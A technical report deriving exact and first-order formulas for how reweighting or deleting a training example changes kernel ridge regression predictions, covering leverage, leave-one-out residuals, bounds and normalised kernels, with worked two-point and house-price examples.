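# Bounding how reweighting training points changes a kernel model's predictions

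## Kernel models, training weights and the question being asked

A kernel model makes predictions by comparing a new input with the examples in its training data. Each comparison gives a similarity score, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these scores. Because each training example has its own term in the sum, one can ask how much a prediction would change if that example had counted for more, for less or not at all. Statisticians have studied versions of this question since the 1970s, largely to find errors and oddities in small data sets. Machine learning researchers took it up later to trace a model's behaviour back to its data.

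### The fitted function

In a model of house prices, training example i consists of an input x_i, such as a house's floor area and distance from the centre of town, and a label y_i, its sale price. A kernel k(x, x') scores the similarity of two houses. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, require k(x, x') to equal the inner product of two feature vectors, the lists of numbers that represent the two inputs. (An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) The lists can be infinitely long because the calculations use only the values of k. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−φ‖x − x'‖²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they grow less alike. The choice of kernel reflects a belief about how smooth the unknown function is (Ting, 2025, *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy*). Here, the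 choice of φ reflects whether we expect prices to change gradually across the town or jump from street to street.

Kernel ridge regression picks the function f that minimises

Σ w_i (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖².

The first part is squared error, with a training weight w_i multiplying the loss of example i. Every w_i starts at 1. The second part is a penalty, with λ (lambda) greater than zero, on the squared norm of f, which grows as the function becomes larger and more jagged. With all weights at 1 there is a closed-form solution, which *Hierarchical Gaussian Processes for Survey Weighting* (2026) states in this same convention:

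f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

Here K is the table of similarities between training examples, k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training example, y lists the labels, and I is the identity matrix. If we let α = (K + λI)⁻¹ y, the formula becomes f(x) = Σ α_i k(x, x_i), the weighted sum of similarities.

The coefficients α_i are easy to confuse with the training weights w_i. The analyst sets w_i, and the fit then produces α_i. Since (K + λI)α = y, we have y − Kα = λα, so each residual r_i = y_i − f(x_i) equals λα_i. An example that the model fits exactly therefore has a coefficient of zero and adds nothing to any prediction.

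In a worked example with two sales, house A sold for 360,000 dollars and house B for 330,000. The labels are the prices in thousands of dollars above a fixed reference of 300,000, so they are 60 and 30. Each house has similarity 1 to itself, the two have similarity 0.5 to each other, and λ is 1. The coefficients are then 28 for A and 8 for B. A third house, C, has similarity 0.8 to A and 0.4 to B, so its prediction is 0.8 × 28 + 0.4 × 8 = 25.6, or 325,600 dollars. For A itself the model predicts 32, which leaves a residual of 60 − 32 = 28, because the penalty pulls fitted prices towards the reference.

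### Changing one weight and refitting

The counterfactual question is how the prediction at x changes if we set w_i to 1 + δ, keep everything else fixed, and minimise the objective again. Setting δ to −1 deletes the example, and setting it to 1 counts it twice. The penalty makes the objective strongly convex, so it has a single minimum and the refitted model is unique. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this uniqueness matters. A neural network can have many equally good solutions, and the one that retraining reaches depends on where the training starts.

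Deleting A from the example leaves only B, and the prediction for C falls by 19.6 to 0.4 × 30/2 = 6. This is the exact change, and because A was deleted, it is also the leave-one-out effect.

Refitting is trivial for two houses and hopeless for a million, at least if one wants the effect of each example in turn. The usual substitute is the influence function, the rate at which a prediction changes as one weight begins to change:

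I_i(x) = ∂f_w(x)/∂w_i, taken at w = 1,

where f_w is the function fitted with weights w. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) gives the same definition for any observable, meaning any number that one can compute from the fitted model. Multiplying the influence by δ gives a first-order estimate of the change, a straight line drawn from the original fit.

For squared error, Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) prove in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that the influence of example i on a prediction equals the example's residual times the rate at which the prediction changes with the label y_i. In kernel ridge regression, that rate is entry i of k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹. For A's effect on C, the rate is 0.373 and A's residual is 28, so the influence is 0.373 × 28 = 10.45. The estimated effect of deleting A is therefore −10.45, but the true effect is nearly twice that.

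The same identity explains the shortfall. Geertsema and Geertsema note that, to first order, deleting an example is equivalent to changing its label to the model's fitted value. If A's label changes from 60 to 32 and its weight stays at 1, the refitted prediction for C falls by exactly 10.45. But the fitted value of 32 depends heavily on A's own label. A model trained on B alone would predict 7.5 for A, and A's label would have to change to 7.5 to reproduce the deletion. The exact formula corrects for this using A's leverage, which measures how strongly A determines its own prediction.

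A guaranteed upper bound is a number that the size of the exact change cannot exceed. One such bound uses an inequality in Hofmann and colleagues, |g(x)|² ≤ k(x, x)‖g‖², which holds for every function g in the kernel's function space. Let g be the new fit minus the old one. The penalty limits the norm of g to at most |δ| |r_i| √k(x_i, x_i)/λ. Together, these two inequalities show that deleting A changes the prediction for C by at most 28. The bound is loose, but it holds whatever other houses the training set contains, provided A's residual is 28.

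| New weight of A | Exact change at C | First-order estimate | Upper bound on size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +7.1 | +10.5 | 28 |
| 0.9 | −1.10 | −1.05 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | −6.8 | −5.2 | 14 |
| 0 | −19.6 | −10.5 | 28 |

For a small reduction in weight, the estimate is within five per cent of the exact effect. For larger changes it is too large when A's weight is doubled and too small when A is deleted, so it can't serve as an upper or a lower bound. The estimate gets worse as λ shrinks, because the model fits its training labels more closely and the residuals approach zero. Geertsema and Geertsema observe that in kernel ridge regression the influence then approaches zero too, but the exact effect of deleting a point need not. In the example, as λ approaches zero, the estimated effect of deleting A tends to zero, while the exact effect tends to −36 and the bound to 60.

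This also happens with more than two data points. In *Assessment of Local Influence*, Cook (1986) plots two cases from a linear regression. Deleting either case moves the fitted values the same distance, but small changes in weight have very different effects for the two cases. The curvatures he reports imply that extrapolating in a straight line from the original fit would predict about 5 per cent of the deletion effect for one case and 99 per cent for the other.

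### Where the influence function comes from

The derivative goes back to Hampel's *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), which studies "essentially the first derivative of an estimator". To compare the robustness of estimators, Hampel treated each one as a function of the data's distribution and asked how it responds to a little extra mass at one point. For instance, a single stray value can shift an ordinary mean arbitrarily far but has a limited effect on a trimmed mean, which discards the extremes.

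Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, instead measures influence by dropping one observation, refitting, and expressing the movement of the coefficients on the scale of their confidence region. An algebraic identity gives the result for every observation from the original regression alone. One of his examples, using yearly US employment figures from 1947 to 1962, shows that a large error alone does not make a point influential. The year 1956 had the largest residual relative to its standard error, but removing 1951 would change the fit most, moving the estimate to the edge of a 35 per cent confidence region. The year 1951 did not have the most unusual inputs either.

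The same paper contains an early guaranteed bound. Cook divides the change in each prediction by that prediction's standard error and shows that this scaled change is never larger than at the deleted point, so if it is negligible there, it is negligible everywhere.

Work on deletion soon moved beyond linear regression. According to *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025), statisticians have studied approximate leave-one-out formulas based on a single Newton step, one step of a standard optimisation method, since at least 1981. The modern use of such estimates in machine learning dates from Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They estimated how removing a training point would change a model's predictions, using −H⁻¹∇L, where ∇L is the gradient of that point's loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Their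 objective averages the losses over n examples, so deleting a point changes its weight by −1/n there and by −1 here. Their derivative is n times larger, so the estimated effect is the same.

Koh and Liang checked the estimates by retraining a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training points with the largest estimated influence on one test image, removed each in turn, and found that the actual changes in test loss closely matched the predicted ones. With 55,000 training images, any single one probably has little leverage, which favours a linear estimate. The result is good evidence that the estimate works in that setting, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy for other points or models. Bae and colleagues later found similarly close agreement for logistic regression but poor agreement for multilayer networks. They trace most of the mismatch in networks to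 a difference in the question being asked, because the estimate approximates retraining that stays close to the existing model rather than retraining from scratch.

### What to fix before computing anything

So far the output has been the prediction f(x), but Koh and Liang mostly track the loss on a test example, and *CUPID* (2025), a paper on choosing training data for robots, tracks a performance measure. A training example's influence can differ between these outputs. For squared error, the influence of example i on the test loss is −2(y − f(x)) I_i(x), which is zero wherever the prediction is exactly right. If C later sells for the predicted 325,600 dollars, A has zero influence on the loss at C, although deleting A would shift the prediction by 19,600 dollars and raise the squared loss from 0 to 384 (with prices in thousands of dollars).

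Suppose a buyer wants to know only whether C is worth more than the reference price. The answer is a predicted class, given by the sign of f(C). The derivative of the sign is zero almost everywhere, so it can't show whether reweighting will change the class. A bound on the change in f(C) can still help, because the class cannot change if the bound is smaller than |f(C)|. In the example, the prediction is 25.6 and the bound is 28, so the bound doesn't rule out a change of class, though a bound below 25.6 would have. The exact refit gives 6, which is still positive, so the class stays the same.

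The analyst must also decide which weights may change, and by how much. Deletion suits a record that may be a gross error, while a milder doubt calls for a range of weights. For example, Cook considers an analyst who assumes that all observations are equally noisy but admits that the true variances could be between half and twice the assumed value, which corresponds to weights from 2 down to 0.5.

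Some doubts about training data concern labels rather than weights. In a dataset of California house values, the 965 most expensive districts share one recorded value because the census capped prices at 500,000 dollars. Geertsema and Geertsema fitted a neural network to most of the data, raised the capped labels by 5 to 50 per cent, and refitted. They then compared the predicted shifts with the real ones, using an R² that equals 1 for exact agreement. Shifts predicted from the response to labels scored between 0.98 and 1.00, while those predicted from influence scored no more than 0.27. Influence did badly because it measures sensitivity to the weight w_i, and testing a suspected wrong price means changing the label y_i while keeping w_i fixed.

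The last choice is whether to keep the kernel and λ fixed. Doing so partly matches ordinary practice. *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026) describes the kernel as fixed during training, with its settings tuned in a separate search. If an analyst repeats that search after every deletion, a bound derived for a fixed kernel does not cover the combined procedure of search and training.

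Even a fixed λ can mean different things in different papers. Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, so on a literal reading, deleting one example also removes 1/n of the penalty. This effect would be negligible with tens of thousands of examples, but with two houses, deleting A would halve λ, and the prediction for C would fall to 8 instead of 6.

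## Computing the exact effect of reweighting one point

Kernel ridge regression spares us the choice between a costly refit and a rough first-order estimate. If the weight of example i goes from 1 to 1 + δ, the prediction at x changes by exactly

δ r_i c(x, x_i) / (1 + δ h_i).

Here r_i is the example's residual, c is the regularised kernel (k adjusted for the training data and the penalty), and h_i = c(x_i, x_i) is the example's leverage. All three come from the original fit. The numerator, δ times the influence function, is the first-order estimate, which leaves out the denominator.

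### Deriving the formula

The derivation is easiest with the feature vectors written out. Let z be the feature vector of x and z_i that of x_i, so that k(x, x_i) = zᵀz_i. The model is then f(x) = zᵀβ for some vector of coefficients β, and ‖f‖² = βᵀβ. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

Mβ = Σ z_j y_j, where M = Σ z_j z_jᵀ + λI.

Changing the weight of example i to 1 + δ adds δ z_i z_iᵀ to M and δ z_i y_i to the right-hand side. The new coefficients β' therefore satisfy

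(M + δ z_i z_iᵀ) β' = Σ z_j y_j + δ z_i y_i.

If we multiply the old coefficients by the same new matrix, we get Σ z_j y_j + δ z_i f(x_i), because z_iᵀβ = f(x_i). Subtracting one equation from the other leaves only the residual on the right:

(M + δ z_i z_iᵀ)(β' − β) = δ r_i z_i.

We still have to invert the matrix on the left. The Sherman-Morrison identity gives the inverse of any matrix that has changed by a multiple of z_i z_iᵀ:

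(M + δ z_i z_iᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − δ M⁻¹ z_i z_iᵀ M⁻¹ / (1 + δ z_iᵀM⁻¹z_i).

Write h_i for z_iᵀM⁻¹z_i. When we multiply the identity by z_i, the right-hand side collapses to M⁻¹z_i / (1 + δh_i). (To check this without the identity, multiply M⁻¹z_i by the new matrix; the result is (1 + δh_i) z_i.) Hence

β' − β = δ r_i M⁻¹z_i / (1 + δ h_i),

and the inner product with z gives the formula at the top of the section, with c(x, x') = zᵀM⁻¹z'.

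*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) derives the same result for ridge regression with an arbitrary weight. It defines ε as the weight removed and the error as the prediction minus the label, so both signs in the numerator flip and the denominator becomes 1 − εh_i. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) proves the deletion case for a more general quadratic penalty. The proof assumes that deleting a row does not change the penalty, which is not true for some common ways of writing the loss.

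### The regularised kernel and leverage

Feature vectors can be infinitely long, so nobody wants to compute M⁻¹ directly. A rearrangement gives c in terms of kernel values alone:

c(x, x') = (1/λ) [k(x, x') − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x')].

The bracket is the raw similarity of x and x' minus the part that the training inputs already account for. When x' is a training input x_i, c(x, x_i) simplifies to entry i of k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹. This entry is the rate at which f(x) changes with the label y_i, the same factor that earlier turned a residual into an influence. The leverage of example i is this rate at x = x_i, so a leverage of 0.9 means that raising y_i by 1 raises the model's prediction at x_i by 0.9.

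The bracket also has a meaning in Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian counterpart of kernel ridge regression that attaches a variance to each prediction. If λ is the variance of the noise in the labels, then λc(x, x) is the part of the variance at x that comes from having too little data. This explains what makes leverage high. Let v_i be that variance at x_i for a model that has seen every training example except i. Then

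h_i = v_i / (v_i + λ).

The leverage h_i is close to 1 when the other examples barely constrain the function at x_i and the penalty is small, and close to 0 when they determine the function there or the penalty is large. If λ is positive, h_i is always less than 1, so the denominator 1 + δh_i is positive for every nonnegative weight.

If m training examples share the same input, each has leverage below 1/m, however small the penalty. One exact copy therefore keeps an example's leverage below 1/2.

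### A two-point example

In this example, two training inputs have k(x_1, x_1) = k(x_2, x_2) = 1 and k(x_1, x_2) = 0.5, their labels are 1 and 0, and λ = 0.5. The test point x has k(x, x) = 1, k(x, x_1) = 0.8 and k(x, x_2) = 0.3. The matrix K + λI has diagonal entries 1.5 and off-diagonal entries 0.5, and its inverse has diagonal entries 0.75 and off-diagonal entries −0.25.

The coefficients are α_1 = 0.75 and α_2 = −0.25, so the prediction is f(x) = 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.525. The residual of the first point is r_1 = λα_1 = 0.375. Its leverage is h_1 = 1 × 0.75 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and c(x, x_1) = 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.525. (This equals f(x) only because the labels happen to be 1 and 0.)

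The product r_1 c(x, x_1) is 0.197, which is the influence of the first point on the prediction. Dividing δ times this number by 1 + 0.625δ gives every exact change:

| New weight of x_1 | Exact change in f(x) | First-order estimate | New residual at x_1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.525 | −0.197 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | −0.143 | −0.098 | 0.545 |
| 2 | +0.121 | +0.197 | 0.231 |
| 10 | +0.267 | +1.772 | 0.057 |
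| no limit | +0.315 | no limit | 0 |

We can confirm the first row by refitting. Without x_1, the only label left is 0, so the refitted model predicts 0 everywhere and f(x) falls by 0.525.

The second point shows that c can be much smaller than k. Its raw similarity to x is 0.3, but c(x, x_2) is only 0.025, because x_1 is much closer to x and already accounts for most of what x_2 could contribute. With r_2 = −0.125 and h_2 = 0.625, deleting x_2 raises the prediction by only 0.008.

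The effect of deleting a point on the variance can also be computed exactly. At fixed λ, removing example i raises the data-related variance at x by λc(x, x_i)² / (1 − h_i). *Forgetting to Improve* (Wendl, Englesson and colleagues, 2026) states this result in terms of the inverse matrix. In the example, deleting x_1 raises this variance from 0.57 to 0.94. The calculation doesn't use the labels, so deleting a point whose residual is zero can raise the variance at x substantially without changing the prediction there.

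### The leave-one-out residual

Putting x = x_i into the exact formula gives the change in the model's prediction for the reweighted example itself, δ r_i h_i / (1 + δh_i). Subtracting this from r_i gives the new residual:

r_i / (1 + δ h_i).

When example i is deleted, its residual becomes r_i / (1 − h_i). This is the leave-one-out residual, the error that a model trained on the other examples would make on example i. House A from the previous section has a residual of 28 and a leverage of 0.467, so its leave-one-out residual is 28 / 0.533 = 52.5. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a model trained on house B alone predicted 7.5 for house A, whose label is 60.

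Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Leave-One-Out Error*, trace the formula for kernels to Stone in 1974, and they prove it without any matrix identity. Suppose we delete example i, refit, and then put the example back with a new label equal to the refitted model's own prediction at x_i. The refitted model makes no error on the restored example, and it already minimised the loss on all the others. It must therefore be the minimiser for the full, relabelled data set as well. Now, the fit to a full data set is linear in the labels, and the prediction at x_i responds to label i at the rate h_i. Writing p for the unknown leave-one-out prediction, this gives

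p = f(x_i) + h_i (p − y_i),

and solving for p yields y_i − p = r_i / (1 − h_i).

The same reasoning applies to every other weight. Geertsema and Geertsema note that slightly up-weighting an example is equivalent, to first order, to moving its label away from the model's fit by δr_i. The exact result is that giving example i the weight 1 + δ has the same effect on every prediction as keeping its weight at 1 and moving its label by δr_i / (1 + δh_i), where r_i / (1 + δh_i) is the residual after the refit. In the two-point example, an unlimited weight on x_1 is equivalent to a label of 1.6, because the model then predicts 0.625 × 1.6 = 1 at x_1.

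The first-order estimate is inaccurate because it uses the residual from before the change. Down-weighting an example makes its residual grow, because the example has less influence on the fit, and up-weighting makes it shrink.

### Why deletion and up-weighting are not symmetric

As the weight of example i rises, the change in the prediction at x levels off at

r_i c(x, x_i) / h_i.

At this ceiling the model fits example i exactly, so extra weight has no further effect. In the two-point example the ceiling is 0.315. Doubling the weight of x_1 reaches 38 per cent of the ceiling, and a weight of 10 reaches 85 per cent.

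Deletion has no comparable protection. Its denominator is 1 − h_i, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. A high-leverage example usually has a small residual, since the model bends to fit it, and the two small numbers can combine into a large effect. Changing λ in the two-point example shows this happening:

| λ | Leverage of x_1 | Deletion, exact | Deletion, first-order | Doubling, exact | Ceiling |
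|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.161 | −0.130 | −0.109 | +0.094 | +0.679 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.525 | −0.197 | +0.121 | +0.315 |
| 0.05 | 0.938 | −0.809 | −0.050 | +0.026 | +0.053 |

With λ = 5, deleting x_1 and doubling its weight have effects of similar size, and the first-order estimate is fairly good. With λ = 0.05, the model already fits x_1 so closely that no amount of extra weight can move f(x) by more than 0.053, but deleting x_1 moves it by 0.809. The first-order estimate of the deletion's effect is too small by a factor of 16.

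In general, the first-order estimate equals the exact effect times 1 + δh_i. The estimate always has the right sign, but its magnitude is too small for deletion, where the factor is 1 − h_i, and too large for up-weighting, where the factor is above 1.

Nickl and colleagues offer another way to see the gap. In this report's notation, the slope of f(x) with respect to w_i at the weight 1 + δ is r_i c(x, x_i) / (1 + δh_i)², and the effect of deletion is minus the average slope between weight 1 and weight 0. For the two-point example, the slope rises from 0.197 at the original fit to 1.4 at weight zero, with an average of 0.525. The influence function uses only the slope at the original fit, which is the smallest in this range.

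How much this correction matters depends on how large the leverages are. They add up to at most the number of features, so with d features and n examples the average leverage is at most d/n. *Rescaled Influence Functions* uses one data set of 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each, where the average leverage is below 0.013 and the correction hardly matters for a typical point. Another has 1,800 images with 2,048 features each, so d/n is above 1 and only the penalty usefully limits leverage. The paper's logistic regression experiments fit this pattern. Ordinary influence estimates are accurate when examples far outnumber features or the penalty is strong, and inaccurate otherwise.

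That paper multiplies each estimated deletion effect by 1/(1 − h_i). This gives the exact answer for kernel ridge regression. For logistic regression, it uses a generalised leverage and gives one Newton step, which is still an approximation. In one experiment, the paper adds a mislabelled test image to the training data of a classifier for trucks and automobiles, then estimates how removing it would change the prediction for that same image. The rescaled estimates are close to the true changes, while the ordinary ones are too small. An analyst who looks for poisoned data by influence alone could therefore overlook the points that the model has fitted most closely.

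The influence function's error preserves the ranking of points when they all have the same leverage, but it can change the ranking when leverages differ. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) gives an example from ordinary linear regression in which the influence function ranks point 8 first, but deleting point 1, which has the highest leverage, changes the test prediction most. The paper presents this as a challenge to the common view that influence functions are reliable at least for linear models. They are reliable for linear models when every leverage is small, but linearity alone doesn't guarantee it.

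Computing the loss from the exact new prediction gives the exact new loss. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) considers how much a training point's own loss rises when the point is left out. This matters for privacy because a large rise makes it easier to tell whether a record was in the training data. For linear regression, the paper derives a first-order estimate of 2r_i²h_i, which becomes 2r_i²h_i / (1 − h_i) when the Hessian is computed from the remaining data. The second estimate corrects the coefficients but still treats the loss as linear. The true rise is r_i² / (1 − h_i)² − r_i². For x_1 in the two-point example, the three values are 0.18, 0.47 and 0.86.

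A closer fit can thus make a model more sensitive to deletion while making it more accurate. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) observed this on real data in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning*. They trained two ridge models on 35,476 structures to predict the formation energy of crystals. One model had 2,048 features, and the other had 8,192 features and a smaller penalty. For each model, they computed the effect of deleting each of 200 structures individually. After deletion, the larger model predicted the deleted structure better than the smaller model did in 132 cases, but its prediction for that structure also moved further in 172 cases. Its median movement was three times as large (0.0152 against 0.0050 electronvolts per atom). The larger model had smaller residuals, but its higher leverages usually more than offset them. Because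 the number of features and the penalty changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

In a controlled test of duplication from the same paper, Polat and colleagues generated data with 90 families of near-identical points and deleted one member of a family. The median squared error on the deleted point was 0.326 times the model's ordinary test error when the family had no other member, and 0.041 times when one relative remained. The leave-one-out residual should be smaller when a near-copy remains, because the copy limits both the residual and the leverage.

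### Summed and averaged losses

Everything so far assumes that the loss is a sum and that λ stays put when an example goes. Many papers instead minimise an average,

(1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + μ‖f‖².

Multiplying the averaged objective by n gives the usual objective with λ = nμ. If we delete an example and average over the remaining n − 1, the effective penalty drops to (n − 1)μ. The refit then has both one fewer example and a weaker penalty, but the exact formula accounts only for the missing example.

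Polat and colleagues use an averaged loss and solve the problem by inserting an intermediate model. First fit all n examples with the smaller penalty (n − 1)μ, and mark the quantities from this fit with a tilde: f̃, r̃_i, c̃ and h̃_i. Deleting example i from the intermediate model leaves its penalty unchanged, so the exact formula applies, and the leave-one-out residual is r̃_i / (1 − h̃_i). Here h̃_i is the adjusted leverage. The total change at the deleted point is then

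f₋ᵢ(x_i) − f(x_i) = μ z_iᵀM̃⁻¹β − h̃_i r̃_i / (1 − h̃_i),

where f₋ᵢ is the model refitted without example i and M̃ = Σ z_j z_jᵀ + (n − 1)μI. (The paper defines residuals as prediction minus label, so its second term has a plus sign.) The first term is the effect of rescaling the penalty, and the second is the effect of removing the row. The same split works at any other input x:

f₋ᵢ(x) − f(x) = [f̃(x) − f(x)] − r̃_i c̃(x, x_i) / (1 − h̃_i).

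In the two-point example, λ = 0.5 corresponds to μ = 0.25. Under a summed loss, deleting x_2 raises f(x) from 0.525 to 0.533, a change of 0.008. Under an averaged loss, the deletion also lowers the penalty from 0.5 to 0.25, and f(x) rises to 0.640, a change of 0.115. Rescaling the penalty first contributes +0.123, and removing the row then contributes −0.008, the opposite sign from its effect under the summed loss.

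With 35,476 examples, the penalty would fall by only 0.003 per cent. But the effect of a typical example also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the two parts can remain comparable however large the data set is. The penalty part, f̃(x) − f(x), does not depend on which example we delete. It therefore shifts all n deletion effects at x by the same amount, which changes their sizes and possibly their signs, but not their order.

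The simplest way to avoid the problem is to set the deleted example's weight to zero and keep dividing by n. The penalty then stays at λ = nμ, and the unadjusted formula is exact. Checking the formula against actual retraining requires retraining code that also keeps dividing by n.

Papers do not always make clear whether they sum or average the training loss. Bachmann and colleagues define the training objective in their main text as an average plus a penalty, but the closed-form solution they give there and the proof in their appendix both use a summed loss. Their leave-one-out formula is correct for the summed version. A reader who used the averaged definition and retrained on n − 1 examples would get slightly different numbers.

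Refitting can change λ in other ways too. Wendl and colleagues estimate the noise variance, which plays the role of λ, from the data and re-estimate it each time they remove a point. Removing a point can then reduce the variance of a prediction, which cannot happen when the noise variance is fixed. The reduction is possible because a point that the kernel fits poorly inflates the noise estimate for all the others, and their method searches for such points. The intermediate-model approach still works here, but each deletion leads to a different λ and needs its own intermediate fit.

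### What the computation costs

One factorisation of K + λI is enough to compute the exact effect of reweighting any single training example. For n examples, the standard Cholesky method takes about n³/3 arithmetic operations, the same as a single fit. Refitting from scratch after deleting each example in turn would repeat that work n times.

Factorising K + λI gives the coefficients α = (K + λI)⁻¹y and the residuals r_i = λα_i. The diagonal entries of the inverse are (1 − h_i)/λ, which give the leverages h_i. For each test point x, one more solve with the same factors computes (K + λI)⁻¹k(x), which gives c(x, x_i) for all i. A few arithmetic operations then give the exact change in the prediction at x when any single example is given any weight.

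Some care is necessary when λ is tiny. Both r_i and 1 − h_i then approach zero, and Bachmann and colleagues point out that their ratio turns into 0/0 in the limit. Cancelling λ first removes the difficulty, since

r_i / (1 − h_i) = α_i / [(K + λI)⁻¹]_ii,

and the right-hand side remains finite at λ = 0 if K is invertible. With x_1 in the two-point example it gives 0.75 / 0.75 = 1, as before.

For large data sets, storage becomes a problem before arithmetic does. The kernel matrix for 35,476 crystals has about 1.26 billion entries, which take up 10 gigabytes in double precision. Polat and colleagues approximate a kernel with a fixed number of random features and work with M, which has 4.2 million entries for 2,048 features. The formula still gives exact reweighting effects, but for the approximate kernel. The effects for the original kernel may differ by an amount that depends on how well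 the random features reproduce k.

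## Normalising the kernel to compare and bound effects

Reweighting a training example changes the model's prediction at that example, and part of that change carries over to the prediction at x. The exact formula for the effect at x, δ r_i c(x, x_i) / (1 + δ h_i), combines the change at the example with how much of it carries over. Dividing the kernel by a measure of the example's own size separates these two quantities, so an analyst can compare training points on one scale and bound an effect when part of the formula is unknown.

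### What raw similarity leaves out

The effect of a training point x_i on the prediction at x depends on what the other training points already determine, whereas k(x, x_i) depends only on x and x_i. The training points most similar to x therefore may not matter most. This is why x_2 hardly affects the prediction at x in the two-point example, despite its raw similarity. A training point can also affect the prediction at an input to which it has no similarity. Suppose a new test input has similarity 0 to x_1 and 0.6 to x_2. The original model predicts 0.6 × (−0.25) = −0.15 there, and without x_1 it predicts 0. Deleting x_1 changes the prediction by 0.15 because x_1 affects the coefficient that the fit assigns to x_2.

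The size of the feature vectors causes a separate problem. Suppose the only feature is floor area in hundreds of square metres, and k(x, x') = xx'. A house of 100 square metres then has similarity 1 to an identical house and 4 to a mansion of 400 square metres. Switching to c doesn't help, since here c(x, x') = xx' / (Σ x_j² + λ), which is also four times as large for the mansion. For equal residuals, though, a small change in the mansion's weight does move every prediction four times as far as the same change in the small house's weight, so a score that removes size also removes part of the effect.

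The difference between k and c matters in practice. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026) study a network that predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. They build a kernel K from the trained network's gradients and show that, to a good approximation, influence depends on K(K + λI)⁻¹. They then use K as a stand-in for this matrix, in which each eigenvalue κ of K becomes κ/(κ + λ). Fewer than ten of their eigenvalues lie between a million and a billion. If λ is far below a million, the corresponding directions count almost equally for influence, even when their eigenvalues in K differ a thousandfold. Distances based on K may still reflect what the network has learned. For example, these distances place CeCoIn₅ near YbRh₂Si₂, a compound with related electronic behaviour but no element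 in common. That closeness is not evidence that reweighting one compound would change the prediction for the other.

### The relative kernel and the cosine-normalised kernel

"Relative" and "normalised" have no single fixed meaning in this literature. The "normalized gradient kernel" of *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) divides k(x, x') by the square root of k(x, x) k(x', x'). Kaplan and colleagues instead divide a squared distance by k(x, x) + k(x', x'), which does not fully remove size: two feature vectors that point the same way but differ threefold in length are still some distance apart. Two definitions, both based on c, are enough here. The relative kernel is

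ρ_i(x) = c(x, x_i) / c(x_i, x_i),

and the cosine-normalised kernel is

cos_i(x) = c(x, x_i) / √(c(x, x) c(x_i, x_i)).

In the Gaussian process interpretation, λc(x, x_i) is the covariance between the unknown function's values at x and x_i, given the training data, and the cosine is their correlation. The relative kernel ρ_i(x) is a regression coefficient. It is the amount by which we should raise our estimate at x if we learn that the function is one unit higher at x_i than expected. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) defines an example's influence as minus the covariance between its loss and the quantity of interest. For kernel ridge regression with noise variance λ, this definition gives r_i c(x, x_i), the ordinary influence function.

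Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) give the closest precedent for the relative kernel in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*. They take the smallest parameter change that moves a network's output at one input by ε and calculate its effect on the output at another. To first order, the output there changes by ε times the inner product of the two output gradients, divided by the squared length of the gradient at the first input. They note that this ratio is not symmetric and also define a symmetric version, the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. Both versions use raw inner products, so they describe a training step on one input alone, without the opposing effect of other examples.

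Refitting includes that pull. In the two-point example, the raw ratio k(x, x_1)/k(x_1, x_1) is 0.8, and the corresponding ratio for x_2 is 0.5. The relative kernel is 0.525/0.625 = 0.84 for x and 0.125/0.625 = 0.2 for x_2. The value for x_2 is much lower than its raw ratio because x_2 has its own label, which limits how far the prediction there moves.

### Exact ratios and the bounds they give

The prediction at the reweighted example itself moves by δ r_i h_i / (1 + δh_i). When we divide the movement at x by this quantity, δ, the residual and the denominator all cancel:

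(change in f(x)) / (change in f(x_i)) = c(x, x_i) / h_i = ρ_i(x).

The ratio is the same for every weight, from deletion to the largest up-weighting. If r_i or h_i is zero, reweighting changes no prediction and the ratio is undefined. In the example, deleting x_1 lowers the prediction at x_1 from 0.625 to 0, so the prediction at x falls by 0.84 × 0.625 = 0.525 and the prediction at x_2 falls by 0.2 × 0.625 = 0.125. Since c does not depend on the labels, an analyst could compute these ratios before collecting any labels.

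The size of the change at x is now a product of three factors:

|ρ_i(x)| × |r_i| × |δ| h_i / (1 + δh_i).

For up-weighting, the last factor stays below 1, so the ceiling from the previous section becomes the bound

|change in f(x)| ≤ |r_i| |ρ_i(x)| for every δ > 0.

For a reduction in weight, the last factor is largest at δ = −1, so

|change in f(x)| ≤ |r_i| |ρ_i(x)| h_i / (1 − h_i) for −1 ≤ δ ≤ 0,

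with equality at deletion. For x_1 the two bounds are 0.375 × 0.84 = 0.315 and 0.315 × 0.625/0.375 = 0.525. If an analyst doubts a weight only within limits, the larger of the changes at the two limits bounds everything between them. For weights from 0.5 to 2, that is 0.143.

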